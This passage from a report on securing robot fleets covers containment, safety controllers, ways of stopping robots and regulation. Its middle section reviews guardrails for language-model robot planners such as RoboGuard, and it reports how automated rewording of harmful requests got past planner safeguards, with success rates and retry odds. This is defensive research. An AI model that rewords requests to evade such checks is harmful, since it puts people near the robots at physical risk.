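A week later CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, urged companies to require a second administrator's approval for actions such as wiping devices. The hospital company could apply this rule to any order that affects more than 50 robots. The rule should also cover new accounts and changes to permissions, as the agency recommends, because an intruder who can create an administrator account could use it to approve their own orders. If engineers did stop the Wuhan robotaxis without authorization, a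 rule like this might have prevented it.

A rate limit would slow an intruder who got past the approval. If the fleet accepted unusual orders for no more than 50 robots an hour, three hours of misuse would affect at most 150 robots. The limit has to be enforced outside the fleet manager, or someone who controls the manager can remove it. In an example from Uptane's guide, a vehicle can restrict how often it receives updates even if the server is compromised.

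Ordinary orders are harder to limit because the robots need thousands of them a day. An intruder could use ordinary delivery orders to send all 50 robots in a hospital to the same lift. A cap on the number of robots heading for one place would prevent this and also help with the kind of crowding seen in Atlanta.

### Finding robots that behave unusually

Operators can compare robots that run the same software and do similar work. A delivery robot deserves a closer look if it contacts a server that none of the others use, or starts sending messages to 40 neighbours. Uptane's guide recommends that the director record anything unusual in the software that a vehicle reports having installed. The director's automated processes should be able to add records but not change or delete them, so that an intruder who takes over those processes can't erase the evidence.

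Comparing robots with one another fails when a harmful update changes them all in the same way. The company also has to compare each robot's current behaviour with its past behaviour, but a legitimate update may then make the entire fleet look suspicious.

False alarms are a serious problem because real compromises are rare. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of healthy robots each day, it will raise ten false alarms a day in the hospital fleet, or 3,650 a year. With one real compromise a year, more than 99.9% of alarms would be false, even if the detector never missed an intruder. Taking ten robots out of service each day for a check may be acceptable, but shutting down a hospital's deliveries after every alarm would not be.

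The company could isolate a hospital's robots only when at least five of the 50 raise an alarm on the same day. Chance alone would then trigger isolation about once a year across all 20 hospitals, but an intruder could control four robots without triggering it. The once-a-year estimate also assumes that false alarms are independent, and they may not be. For example, a newly polished floor could make 50 healthy robots slip and raise alarms on the same morning.

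### Isolating suspects without creating a new weakness

A compromised robot may ignore an order to disconnect, so other systems have to isolate it. The servers cancel its credential, the network blocks its traffic, and the other robots reject its messages. This limits further spread of the compromise but does not stop the robot from moving.

The isolation system is also a shared control channel. Anyone who took it over could cut off all 1,000 robots, and an intruder could fake signs of a compromise to make it isolate healthy ones. Safeguards can also cause outages by accident. The December outage began with a kill switch, and Cloudflare (2026) traced another outage, on 20 February 2026, to automation it was introducing to make changes safer.

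To limit this danger, each hospital could have its own isolation system, with authority over 50 robots but no power to steer them or install software. Letting the system isolate a whole hospital automatically, but requiring a person's approval before it isolates a second, makes more sense than a strict limit such as five robots an hour. An error or takeover would then interrupt one hospital's deliveries and leave the other 19 running. The strict limit would reduce the damage from false alarms, but it would be far too slow for a Bluetooth compromise that spreads in seconds.

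Staff also need backup access for when the usual tools fail. Cloudflare's engineers depended on security tools that ran on the company's own network, so an outage could lock them out. Cloudflare has since created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. An intruder could also use this backup access, so it needs the same protection as the main route. Recorded Future recommends planning how to remove robots in an emergency and working out the cost of the downtime beforehand. For the hospitals, that means having enough porters to carry urgent medicines by hand.

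### Buying from two suppliers

The company could also buy half its robots from a second maker, so that a flaw in one maker's software would affect 500 robots instead of 1,000. But it would then be exposed to both makers' flaws. If each maker has a 10% chance per year of a flaw that an intruder exploits, and the chances are independent, the company's yearly risk of losing control of at least half the fleet rises from 10% to 19%, while its risk of losing control of the whole fleet falls from 10% to 1%.

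In December 2025, an error at Cloudflare affected only the older version of a program. A replacement written in the programming language Rust kept working, so the difference in software protected some customers. Two weeks earlier, however, an error in a Rust program had contributed to an outage of more than two hours.

A second supplier may also be less secure than the first. Surve and colleagues scored three humanoids, Pepper, G1 EDU and Digit, on their defences against known attacks, and the scores ranged from 39.9% to 79.5%. The company would also need more spare parts, staff training and security checks. The two suppliers may still rely on the same operating system or AI model, so their failures would be less independent than the calculation assumes.

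For most operators, narrow permissions and staged updates are a better first use of money than a second supplier. A second supplier makes more sense when losing the whole fleet would be far worse than losing half of it, as it might be for a hospital that can no longer deliver medicines without robots.

### How widely operators use these measures

Protection for communications is the most mature defence. Sabouri rates it at 7 to 9 for four-legged robots on a nine-point scale of technical readiness, which means it works in the field. Defences for the robots' perception and for their human operators are mostly experimental, at 3 to 5. Surve and colleagues describe detecting intrusions and unusual behaviour in robot software as something researchers have proposed.

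Several of these measures are used on cars, servers or office computers, but there is less evidence that they are used on robots. Uptane first appeared as a formal standard in 2019, and version 2.1.0 followed in 2023. The project says Uptane is now used in industrial robotics, but does not say on how many robots.

| Measure | Grade | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | Used in deployed robot fleets | Spot |
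| Permissions limited to one robot | Used in deployed robot fleets | Repairs to household robots' cloud services |
| Short-lived credentials | Proposed for robots | Expiring signatures in vehicle updates |
| Network division | Used in deployed fleets | Separate cloud regions for Shark vacuums |
| Two update servers and several key holders | Used in deployed fleets, mainly vehicles | Uptane |
| Staged release with automatic rollback | Used in deployed server fleets | Cloudflare |
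| Second approval for large commands | Used for office devices, proposed for robots | Microsoft Intune |
| Rate limits on fleet-wide commands | Proposed for robots | Vehicles' limits on updates |
| Detection across a fleet | Tested in research | Simulations in which robots check each other |
| Automatic isolation of suspects | Tested in research | Simulated shutdown of single robots, not of whole sites |
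| Different software or suppliers | Tested in research | Experiments with independently written programs |

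## Limits inside the robot and safe ways to stop it

Even if containment keeps an intruder out of 19 of 20 hospitals, the twentieth may still have 50 compromised delivery robots. The harm each robot can do depends on limits the intruder can't change and on whether staff can stop it safely. The most dependable limits are in the safety controller, which works separately from the main computer.

### How a safety controller works

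On a robot with an arm, the main computer tells each joint how to move. The safety controller measures what the joints actually do and makes three checks many times a second:

- **Speed:** it compares each joint's position with the previous reading.
- **Reach:** it calculates where the hand is from the joint angles and the length of each part of the arm.
- **Force:** it estimates how hard the robot is pushing from the current in the motors or from sensors in the joints.

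If a value exceeds its limit, the controller slows the motors or cuts their power. It does this regardless of the robot's task or who gave the order, so the limits apply to forged commands as well as genuine ones.

This protection requires the controller to be independent of the main computer. The controller needs its own processor and its own connection to the sensors, because a compromised main computer could report a false speed. It also needs a direct connection to the motors' power supply, because an intruder could block a stop command sent through the main computer.

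Update rights are easier to overlook. If a safety controller accepts new limits from the maker's ordinary update server, one harmful update could raise the limits on all 1,000 robots. A safer design allows changes to the limits only when a technician connects a cable or turns a key on the robot. Vermeer and colleagues suggest allowing software updates only while a robot is at rest and wired to an authorized charging station. This would block wireless updates and updates during a task, but a harmful file on the maker's server could still reach the robot through the cable.

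Safety controllers can also fail without an intruder. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that its MR-1 industrial arm has 47 safety functions certified to performance level d, the second-highest of five grades in the standard ISO 13849-1. That level allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. A fleet of 1,000 robots running day and night accumulates 8.76 million hours a year, so it could have almost nine such failures a year for each safety function. A failure would matter only if the robot also did something the function should have prevented.

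### Speed, energy and stopping distance

A moving robot's energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 50-kilogram robot moving at 3 metres per second carries 225 joules, about as much as a 15-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 metres, according to Sabouri. Halving its speed to 1.5 metres per second cuts the energy by three quarters, to 56 joules, equivalent to dropping the same weight from 38 centimetres.

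The MR-1 can move a load of up to 5 kilograms at up to 10 metres per second. At those limits, the load would have 250 joules of kinetic energy, more than the whole 50-kilogram robot would have at 3 metres per second. The arm is meant to work near people without a fence, so it has sensors that detect people and slow it down.

A lower speed also shortens the stopping distance. Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, gives the formula

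stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a) + margin

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the deceleration. For a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.25 seconds, a deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared and a margin of 0.2 metres, the answer is 0.95 metres. If a pallet hides part of the aisle and the robot can be sure of only 0.8 metres of free space, it is going too fast. At 1 metre per second it would need 0.76 metres and could continue.

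Speed limits are less effective on walking robots. If a 50-kilogram humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 70 centimetres, the fall releases about 340 joules, even if the robot was standing still. A strict limit on leg speed could even cause a fall, because a robot may have to step quickly to keep its balance when someone bumps into it.

A robot's force limit depends on its job. Nguyen and colleagues describe a control method that lets a Unitree G1 hug people and help them stand up, with a force threshold adjustable from 5 to 15 newtons. Lifting a 70-kilogram patient takes almost 700 newtons, enough to injure someone if the robot applies it in the wrong place. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength and range of motion of elder-care robots so that they don't pinch anyone while lifting.

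### Standards for arms and for robots that balance

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its first part covers the robot itself, and its second covers how an installer builds it into a workplace. The current edition of the first part (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for safe design, risk reduction measures and the information users receive. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine because much of the danger depends on the tool and surroundings that the installer adds. Industrial robots that share space with people commonly either slow down and stop as a person approaches or limit how hard they can hit or squeeze.

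The first part of ISO 10218 does not apply to consumer products or to places open to the public. The British standards body BSI points out that ISO 10218 also leaves out the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that must balance, and ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots, does not address industrial sites. Therefore, none of the three standards fully covers a humanoid in a factory.

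ISO 25785-1 should fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft open for consultation, so its requirements could still change. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, said publication was planned for about May 2028, according to ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard. A second part will deal with integrating these robots into workplaces.

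Even when finished, the standard will not cover humanoids that perform in theme parks or guide visitors, because it applies only where the public is excluded or has restricted access. It also leaves out robots that a person steers continuously and inherently dangerous loads, such as acids and molten metal.

Most of this work concerns single robots or single workplaces. The American R15.08 standards also cover industrial mobile robot fleets, and their third part, from 2026, sets out users' responsibilities, according to the standards institute ANSI. All these standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

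### Harm that takes little force

A robot can injure people without exceeding any limit on speed or force. Barez (2026), in *AI robots can go rogue*, gives the example of pouring boiling water from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

Tools concentrate force, so a robot pressing with 10 newtons through a blade whose edge has a thousandth of the area of a fingertip exerts a thousand times the pressure it would through the fingertip. Moving a door also takes little force, and a robot can block an emergency exit without touching anyone. *RoboSafe* (2025) describes two fire risks that involve little force. Switching on a microwave is safe if it contains food but dangerous if it contains a metal fork, and a stove becomes dangerous when a robot turns it on and fails to turn it off. With chemicals, the harm may depend entirely on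 which bottle the robot picks up.

A safety controller that measures only joints cannot distinguish a harmful action from a harmless one that uses the same movements. Designers can reduce the danger by giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, as Vermeer and colleagues recommend. For example, a hospital delivery robot with a locked compartment and no arms can't pour anything. A robot that needs hands also needs a system that checks the effects of its actions.

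### How RoboGuard checks a plan

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built such a check for robots with language-model planners. Their system, RoboGuard, works in five steps:

1. Before the robot starts work, its designer writes general rules, such as not harming people, and describes what the robot can do.
2. As the robot moves, it builds a map of places and objects, including people.
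3. A second language model applies each rule to the current map. It never sees the user's instructions, so a user can't talk it out of the rules.
4. The model writes the result in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or never happen. One such statement might be that the robot must never go to the place where a certain person is standing.
5. An ordinary program compares the planner's proposed actions with these statements. If they conflict, it replaces the plan with one that complies.

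The last step comes with a mathematical proof that the resulting plan will obey the statements, but a language model wrote the statements, so they may be wrong or incomplete. In some tests, for example, the model had to recognize that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool.

Tests of RoboGuard covered seven kinds of harmful request, including running into a person and blocking an emergency exit, with ten wordings of each in three simulated settings. Without RoboGuard, the planner refused almost all the plain requests, but it produced harmful plans in 92.3% of cases when an automated method reworded them to get past its safeguards. RoboGuard cut this to 2.3%, or to 5.2% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal workings. It blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real wheeled robot, it stopped all the reworded harmful requests, which had always succeeded without it.

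A rate of 2.3% is low for one request, but an intruder can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2.3% chance, 30 attempts would give about a 50% chance of at least one success. A robot should therefore alert staff after a few blocked plans. If every robot uses the same check, a request that gets past one may also get past the whole fleet.

### Later tests and successors

RoboGuard did much worse in other researchers' tests. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, compared six checks in a simulated home. They used 300 safe instructions and 300 dangerous ones, which involved hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning and were disguised in five ways. In the simulation, 47.7% of the attacks led to harm without a check, compared with 23.9% with RoboGuard. One likely reason for the worse result is that the original tests were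 mostly about where a robot goes, while the household tests involved many more objects and ways to misuse them.

The benchmark also shows how much useful work each check prevents:

| Check | Attacks that caused harm | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only, applied to plans | 21.2% | 53.0% |
| EMBGuard, text only, applied to plans | 19.6% | 45.8% |
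| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe, which checks every action just before the robot performs it, was the safest but blocked 91% of the safe instructions. An owner would probably switch off a check that refuses so many safe jobs. RoboSafe's developers had reported that robots kept nearly all of their original performance, so the result depends heavily on the test. Llama Guard and EMBGuard missed more attacks when given camera images as well as text, possibly because the images mostly showed harmless household objects.

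Some of these checks are also too slow to prevent a collision. RoboGuard's own processing took an average of 7.6 seconds per task and RoboSafe's took 22.8 seconds, because both consult a large language model. Llama Guard and EMBGuard took less than a second, and AgentSpec, which only applies fixed rules, took almost no time. A slow check can still screen a plan before the robot starts, but the safety controller has to react when someone steps into the robot's path.

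*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents CORE, a successor to RoboGuard that needs no map in advance. A model infers rules from camera images, such as staying away from the area around a wet-floor sign. CORE then marks the unsafe areas on a grid and changes the robot's motion as little as possible to avoid them. It prevented nearly five times as many unsafe plans as methods that could not infer rules from their surroundings. But it has to recognize a dangerous area before the robot enters it, and its rules cover where the robot moves rather than what it does with its hands.

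*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes SafeGate, which can ask for important details missing from an instruction, such as what is in the bottle the robot should fetch. If SafeGate detects a violation during a task, it halts the robot and rejects every later action, so the planner cannot override the halt. In the team's own benchmark, SafeGate accepted none of 100 unsafe commands, while RoboGuard accepted 39. SafeGate also accepted 77 of 83 safe commands. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be about 3%, and the results on a real robot were only descriptive. For chemicals, *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory safety rules into automatic checks, but its developers tested it only in simulation.

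A check can also approve an unsafe action because the robot's information is wrong. In an example from Or, who runs a company called STATE16, a robot is told to move to a pallet. The instruction is harmless and the motor controller may accept the speed, but an out-of-date map or a hidden pallet makes the aisle look safer than it is. To prevent this, Or argues that a robot should also have to show that its information is reliable enough before it moves.

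All these checks do little against an intruder who controls the computer they run on. To keep working in that case, a check would have to run on separate hardware that controls whether commands reach the motors. Barez similarly calls for protection that does not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

### Four ways to stop

Once something has gone wrong, the quickest way to stop a robot is to cut the power to its motors. In a controlled stop, the motors bring the robot to rest first, and the power may then go off. A robot can also move to a safe place before it shuts down, or continue its task using only its own sensors and computer. The last option suits a lost connection better than a compromise. The right choice depends on the machine and on what it is doing:

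| Way to stop | Humanoid near people | Car on a highway | Robot lifting a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut power | Falls over | May lose steering and stop in a lane | May drop the patient or lock in place |
| Controlled stop | Kneels or sits down | Brakes in its lane | Holds the patient still |
| Move to a safe place | Walks to a clear area and sits | Pulls over to the roadside | Lowers the patient onto the bed |
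| Continue locally | Finishes its task | Drives to the next exit or its destination | Completes the transfer |

For a humanoid, kneeling is usually better than falling, but it requires working balance software. Sabouri writes that even a 50-millisecond delay, which would not affect a wheeled robot, can make a four-legged robot miss a step and fall on stairs. An intruder who controls the main computer may also prevent a humanoid from kneeling, so the safety controller could give the robot three seconds to get down and then cut the power if it is still standing. The fall might hurt someone nearby, but a hijacked humanoid that stays upright could be worse.

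A car on a highway should almost never cut its power or stop in its lane, since other drivers may run into it, as happened in Wuhan. At 30 metres per second, a car that needs ten seconds to reach the roadside travels up to 300 metres on the way. It needs steering, brakes and sensors that work for that long without the network, and preferably a backup computer that can take over if the main one is compromised.

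A robot holding a patient has to keep supporting the person's weight. Brakes that lock when the power fails would prevent a drop, but they could leave the patient hanging or squeezed. The robot therefore needs enough backup power to lower the patient slowly, and a manual release that a nurse can use if that fails.

### RAND's order of priorities

Vermeer and colleagues propose that regulators require safe shutdown modes for malfunctioning robots, with this order of priorities:

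1. Avoid people.
2. Avoid critical infrastructure.
3. Move to a safe area and wait for repair.

A ground robot that malfunctions in a crowded square could stop and wait until its path is clear, while a drone would need somewhere to land, or at least somewhere to crash without killing anyone. For other robots, a safe place to stop might be a marked corner of a room or the side of a road.

The order is sensible, but a robot that avoids everyone nearby can still delay an ambulance, as a stopped robotaxi did in San Francisco. The first priority should therefore include people affected indirectly. The rules also work better against faults than against hijacking, because an intruder can ignore them unless a separate controller enforces them.

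### A remote stop can end an attack or cause one

An operator who discovers an attack will want to stop many robots at once. Vermeer and colleagues suggest that regulators could require robots to have a receiver for shutdown signals and an encrypted link through which authorized people can take control. The shutdown signal would have to reach the safety controller directly, since a compromised main computer could discard it.

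A remote stop is also a control channel shared by the fleet, so an intruder could jam the signal to keep compromised robots moving, or steal the stop key and halt every healthy robot. This is a practical concern, because a flaw in the Vision 60 let strangers operate its emergency stop without a login. A red button on the robot's body is much safer in this respect. Anyone can press it, but each press stops only one robot.

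Like the isolation system, the stop key needs to be separate for each hospital and unable to steer robots or change their software. Restarting is harder to arrange. If operators can restart robots remotely, an intruder with an operator's account can undo the stop. Requiring a five-minute visit to each robot avoids this, but restarting a fleet of 1,000 then takes 83 hours of work. A reasonable middle course is to visit only the robots that may be compromised and require two people to approve a remote restart of the rest.

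### Permission that expires

RoboRebound stops a robot when its tokens from nearby robots expire. A server could issue similar permissions to a whole fleet, each lasting a minute and renewed every 20 seconds, and the safety controller would bring a robot to a safe stop when its permission ran out. A stop command and an expiring permission have opposite weaknesses when the network fails:

| Situation | Stop command | Expiring permission |
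|---|---|---|
| The network works and the operator wants to stop | The robot stops almost immediately | The robot stops within a minute |
| The network fails by accident | The robot keeps working, but nobody can stop it remotely | Every robot that loses contact stops within a minute |
| An intruder jams the signal | Compromised robots keep moving | Compromised and healthy robots both stop |
| An intruder takes over the server | The intruder can halt the fleet | The intruder can halt the fleet, or keep compromised robots running |

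The length of the permission determines how often the fleet stops for no good reason. Suppose a hospital's Wi-Fi fails 30 times a month, usually for less than a minute, and only one failure lasts longer than five minutes. A ten-second permission might stop the robots up to 30 times a month, while a five-minute permission would stop them about once. But a compromised robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 15 metres before a ten-second permission expired, and 450 metres before a five-minute one did. Robots could slow down in stages as their permission runs out, which would reduce the danger without stopping work after every brief failure.

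A server inside the hospital could issue the permissions, so the robots would keep working if they lost the maker's cloud service. The safety controller has to check each permission itself, and each permission and each key should work for only one robot.

Some robots should not stop the moment a permission expires. A lifting robot could check its permission before it picks up a patient and then finish the lift whatever happens to the network. A robotaxi could start a trip only with a new permission, and pull over at the next safe place if it lost contact for too long. If the Wuhan cars did stop because they lost their connection to the cloud, they were following a rule much like an expiring permission, but in moving traffic.

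Operators can also combine the two methods. The stop command works quickly while the network is up, and the expiring permission covers jamming and network failures. Combining them causes more accidental stops, which are acceptable for a delivery robot that can wait beside a wall, but acceptable for a car on a highway only if it can reach the roadside by itself.

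## Laws, standards and proposed restrictions

These limits and stops cost money, and many makers will build them into their robots only if a law or a customer requires it. Legislators wrote most product safety law for single machines. An assessor examines a sample, and if it passes, the maker may sell a million copies. This works for a sharp edge or a weak brake but less well for a stolen update key, because each of the million robots may be safe on its own and all of them may still obey the thief.

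Some newer rules also deal with faults that reach many machines at once. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Rule | Status | One robot or many? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most others from 11 December 2027 | Both, since it covers makers' cloud services |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Mainly one machine |
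| EU AI Act, duties for AI in machinery | Not yet in force | Mainly one AI system |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | In force in the EU, Japan and elsewhere | Both, for road vehicles |
| China's GB 44721-2026 | Applies from 1 July 2027 | Mainly one vehicle, with rules for lost connections |
| US limits on foreign-made ground robots | In force since 28 July 2026, for new models | Many, but judged by place of production |

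### European duties on robot makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to treating robots as a fleet, because it covers products that connect to a network or another device, along with the maker's own cloud service if the product needs it for any of its functions. It would cover server faults like those that exposed the Romo and Shark vacuums. From December 2027, makers must sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect them from unauthorized access and repair new flaws for a support period that is normally at least five years. Security updates should install automatically by default where that suits the product, though owners can opt out. Makers must also give outsiders a way to report flaws. Hypershell has refused to accept such reports, and would break this rule if it did the same for exoskeletons sold in the EU after that date.

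The reporting duties already apply, even to older products. A maker that learns someone is actively exploiting a flaw must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. These reports could quickly reveal a hijacked fleet. But a flaw that only researchers have tested does not count as actively exploited, so a maker in SharkNinja's position could take four months to fix one without reporting anything.

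The Act also sets no limit on how many robots one key or account may command. Makers must assess their products' risks and choose suitable protection. This might lead some to divide their fleets among several keys, but others could decide that one well-guarded key is enough.

Under the Machinery Regulation, connecting another device must not make a machine dangerous, and makers must protect safety-related software against accidental and deliberate corruption. The machine must also keep evidence of any intervention in that software. If 50 hospital robots misbehaved on the same morning, investigators could use these records to find out when someone changed each robot's software. Driverless mobile machines must let a supervisor stop them remotely, which adds a control channel that makers will have to protect. The regulation largely leaves cars and household appliances to other laws.

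The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats some AI that performs a safety function in a machine as high-risk. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and make the systems robust and secure. Robot makers do not have to meet these duties yet. The duties were to apply to AI in machinery from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028.

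Assessing one AI system can still protect a fleet, because every robot may run the same model. If a test shows that a planner mistakes a glass door for an open doorway, correcting the error helps every robot that uses that planner. But that test would not reveal a shortage of remote staff like the one in San Francisco.

### UN rules for vehicles

Carmakers already have duties that continue after a sale. Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker needs an approved system for managing cyber risks, which authorities must reassess at least every three years. It has to watch for attacks on cars on the road and report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation's list of threats includes an intruder using the maker's servers to attack cars and the loss of a server that cars depend on, which is one of the two explanations for the Wuhan stoppage.

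Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates from tampering, track which version each vehicle has and check that a new version is compatible. If an update fails, the car must return to the old version or enter a safe state. The regulation does not require carmakers to test an update on a small group of cars first, so a correctly signed update with a hidden fault could still reach a whole fleet in one night.

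The United States is not a party to the agreement behind these two regulations, so Waymo's American cars do not have to comply. China has its own mandatory standards on both subjects, which apply to new vehicle types from July 2026, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). This guide links to the official texts, but its compiler prepared it with language models and warns that it is not authoritative.

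A worldwide rule on fleets is probably years away. The UN's newer rules, Regulation 185 and a parallel global technical regulation, cover automated driving itself. In November 2026 China, the EU, the United States and four other countries jointly proposed work on amending them. The target dates are January 2028 or sooner for the first drafts and January 2029 for the final ones.

### China after the Wuhan stoppage

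China reportedly stopped issuing new robotaxi permits in April 2026, after Apollo Go's cars stopped in Wuhan. The Straits Times reported in late July that permits had resumed after regulators completed a safety review in June. 凤凰网 reported that most of the Wuhan cars were still under covers in remote car parks on 9 July. A permit freeze keeps fleets from growing while investigators look for a cause, but it does not fix cars already operating in other cities, which may have the same weakness.

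GB 44721-2026, China's first mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems, is a more lasting change. Officials approved it on 30 July 2026, but work on it began in 2025, as Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026) reports, so it was not simply a response to Wuhan. It covers passenger and goods vehicles that drive themselves under set conditions, whether or not a person must be ready to take over. It does not cover pavement delivery robots or humanoids.

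The version submitted for approval in June required a car to cope using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote help fails, 凤凰网 reports. The final text is now public and also covers remote assistance, according to TechNode. It contains rules on when a car must seek a minimal risk condition and how it should get there. These requirements address what happened in Wuhan if the cars lost contact with the cloud, but not if Baidu's engineers told them to stop.

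The standard's main benchmark also suits single cars better than fleets. An automated system must be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver, and must not create unreasonable risks for other road users. Cars that each meet this benchmark could still block a city if they all stopped on the same evening for the same reason, which a hundred attentive drivers would not do. Assessors could look for this danger when they review a maker's safety file, but the required tests, in simulation, on a track and on the road, mostly concern how a vehicle drives.

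*China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* (Global Times, 2026) reports that a Baidu company, Huawei's car technology company and 18 vehicle makers helped draft the standard. Companies with fleets can offer useful help because they know how fleets fail, but they also benefit from requirements that their cars can already meet.

*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* reports that Shanghai's new rules for test and demonstration vehicles require companies to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. A company with ten recovery crews could not do this if a hundred cars stopped together. The city also requires one remote safety officer per car by default, or one for every three with special approval. A fleet of 1,000 would therefore need at least 334 officers on duty, whereas Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty for thousands of cars.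 Waymo's assistants have a narrower job, so the two figures are not equivalent. Shanghai's ratio would still make an overload like San Francisco's much less likely, but it would also remove much of the saving from driverless cars.

A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law, published in August 2026, would let authorities order a manufacturer to suspend the use of an automated driving system that endangers traffic. They could also require recalls and repairs. The draft had passed only its first reading when the comment period ended in September, so it is not yet law.

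### American limits on foreign-made robots

The United States has instead chosen to restrict robots made abroad, beginning with drones. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio equipment, put essentially all foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List of products that endanger national security, according to Wiley Rein's *In Unexpected First-of-Its-Kind Action, FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*. New products on the list can't receive the authorization that most electronic devices need before import or sale. Later changes exempted some drones, including toys and models on an approved military list.

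On 28 July 2026 the agency added mobile ground robots made in any foreign country. A robot falls under the rule if it meets all of these conditions, set out in The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026):

- It moves over the ground and can operate at a distance from a person.
- It weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including its dock.
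- It has a sensor that perceives its surroundings.
- It can communicate at 200 kilobits per second or faster.
- Software controls its movement, perception, data collection or remote commands.

The definition covers humanoids and robot dogs and, according to the agency's guidance, also vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers (National Law Review, *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, 2026). It excludes fixed industrial arms, medical robots and connected road vehicles. Robotaxis fall under a separate Commerce Department rule, which restricts Chinese and Russian software in connected cars from the 2027 model year.

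The rule applies only to new models. Owners may keep their robots, and shops may keep importing and selling models that were already authorized, according to the FCC (2026). Some fleets of older foreign robots could therefore continue to grow. The rule also does not limit what the federal government buys. In July, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would stop the military from using Chinese robots, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026).

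Makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption. By late October it had approved products from seven companies, including the Swedish mower maker Husqvarna and the South Korean firm T-Robotics. Applicants must describe their owners and suppliers and provide a plan for moving production to the United States, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Exemptions therefore depend on industrial policy as well as security.

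Other limits remain proposals. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in June, would put certain humanoids and four-legged robots from adversary countries on the same list (Ripon Advance, *GUARD Act offered by Moolenaar, Obernolte targets robot imports*, 2026). The FCC's later rule is broader in most respects, covering all foreign countries and more kinds of robot. In October the president declared imports of robotics and industrial machinery a threat to national security. The declaration could lead to tariffs or quotas, but none had followed by mid-November, and negotiators must report by about 26 April 2027 (Mintz, *White House Issues Proclamation On Robotics*, 2026). For drones, the FCC has proposed going further by stopping imports of "military-grade" foreign models that it approved earlier (Pillsbury, 2026).

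### The security case and the objections

The best argument for restricting robots by origin is that neither testing nor signatures can stop a harmful update that a government orders the maker to sign. The FCC quotes a warning from the national security agencies behind the rule that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots". Robbins (2026), speaking for an industry association at a House hearing in July, argued that Chinese firms, helped by large subsidies, shipped about 90% of the world's humanoids in 2025, and that the United States could still act because the market was small. The association's members may gain from such restrictions, but the 90% figure is similar to other estimates.

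The published evidence is weaker than this argument. The agencies cited three security reports, which covered thousands of exposed household robots, the UniPwn flaw and the hidden service in Unitree's Go1. The reports show that outsiders could gain unauthorized access, but not that any government has used robots against their owners. Carelessness could explain each flaw. The agencies may have secret evidence that the public can't assess.

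American companies make the same mistakes. SharkNinja's server fault probably exposed far more devices than DJI's did. When INCIBE published the flaws in the Vision 60, a robot made by Ghost Robotics, it knew of no solution for them. A ban on foreign products would not fix either company's software, and it might increase the danger from shared flaws if American buyers came to depend on two or three domestic makers.

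The test for a domestic robot also doesn't cover who holds the update keys and runs the servers, which determines who controls a fleet. A robot qualifies if its maker assembles it in the United States and at least 65% of the value of its components is American, a share that rises to 75% in 2029. A robot could therefore pass and still take its software from a server abroad, while one assembled in South Korea could fail even if an American hospital held all its keys.

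Founders of robotics firms told reporters that the 65% threshold was almost impossible to reach because American suppliers don't offer some motors and sensors, according to Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out*. Some employees reportedly brought parts from China in their luggage to keep prototypes working. Two American makers, Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics, welcomed the protection from cheaper competitors. The drone market suggests how large the effect could be. Chinese exports of civilian drones to the United States fell by 60% to 70% in a year after the FCC listed DJI, as Tom's Hardware's *Foreign-made robot vacuums caught up in FCC robot ban* reports.

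The restrictions could also interfere with repairs. The FCC's rules normally limit changes to equipment on the Covered List, so the agency issued a waiver for updates that fix flaws or keep devices compatible with other software. The waiver lasts until at least 1 January 2029. If it then lapsed, people could keep using older foreign robots, but the makers might no longer be allowed to repair them, which would make the robots easier targets for intruders.

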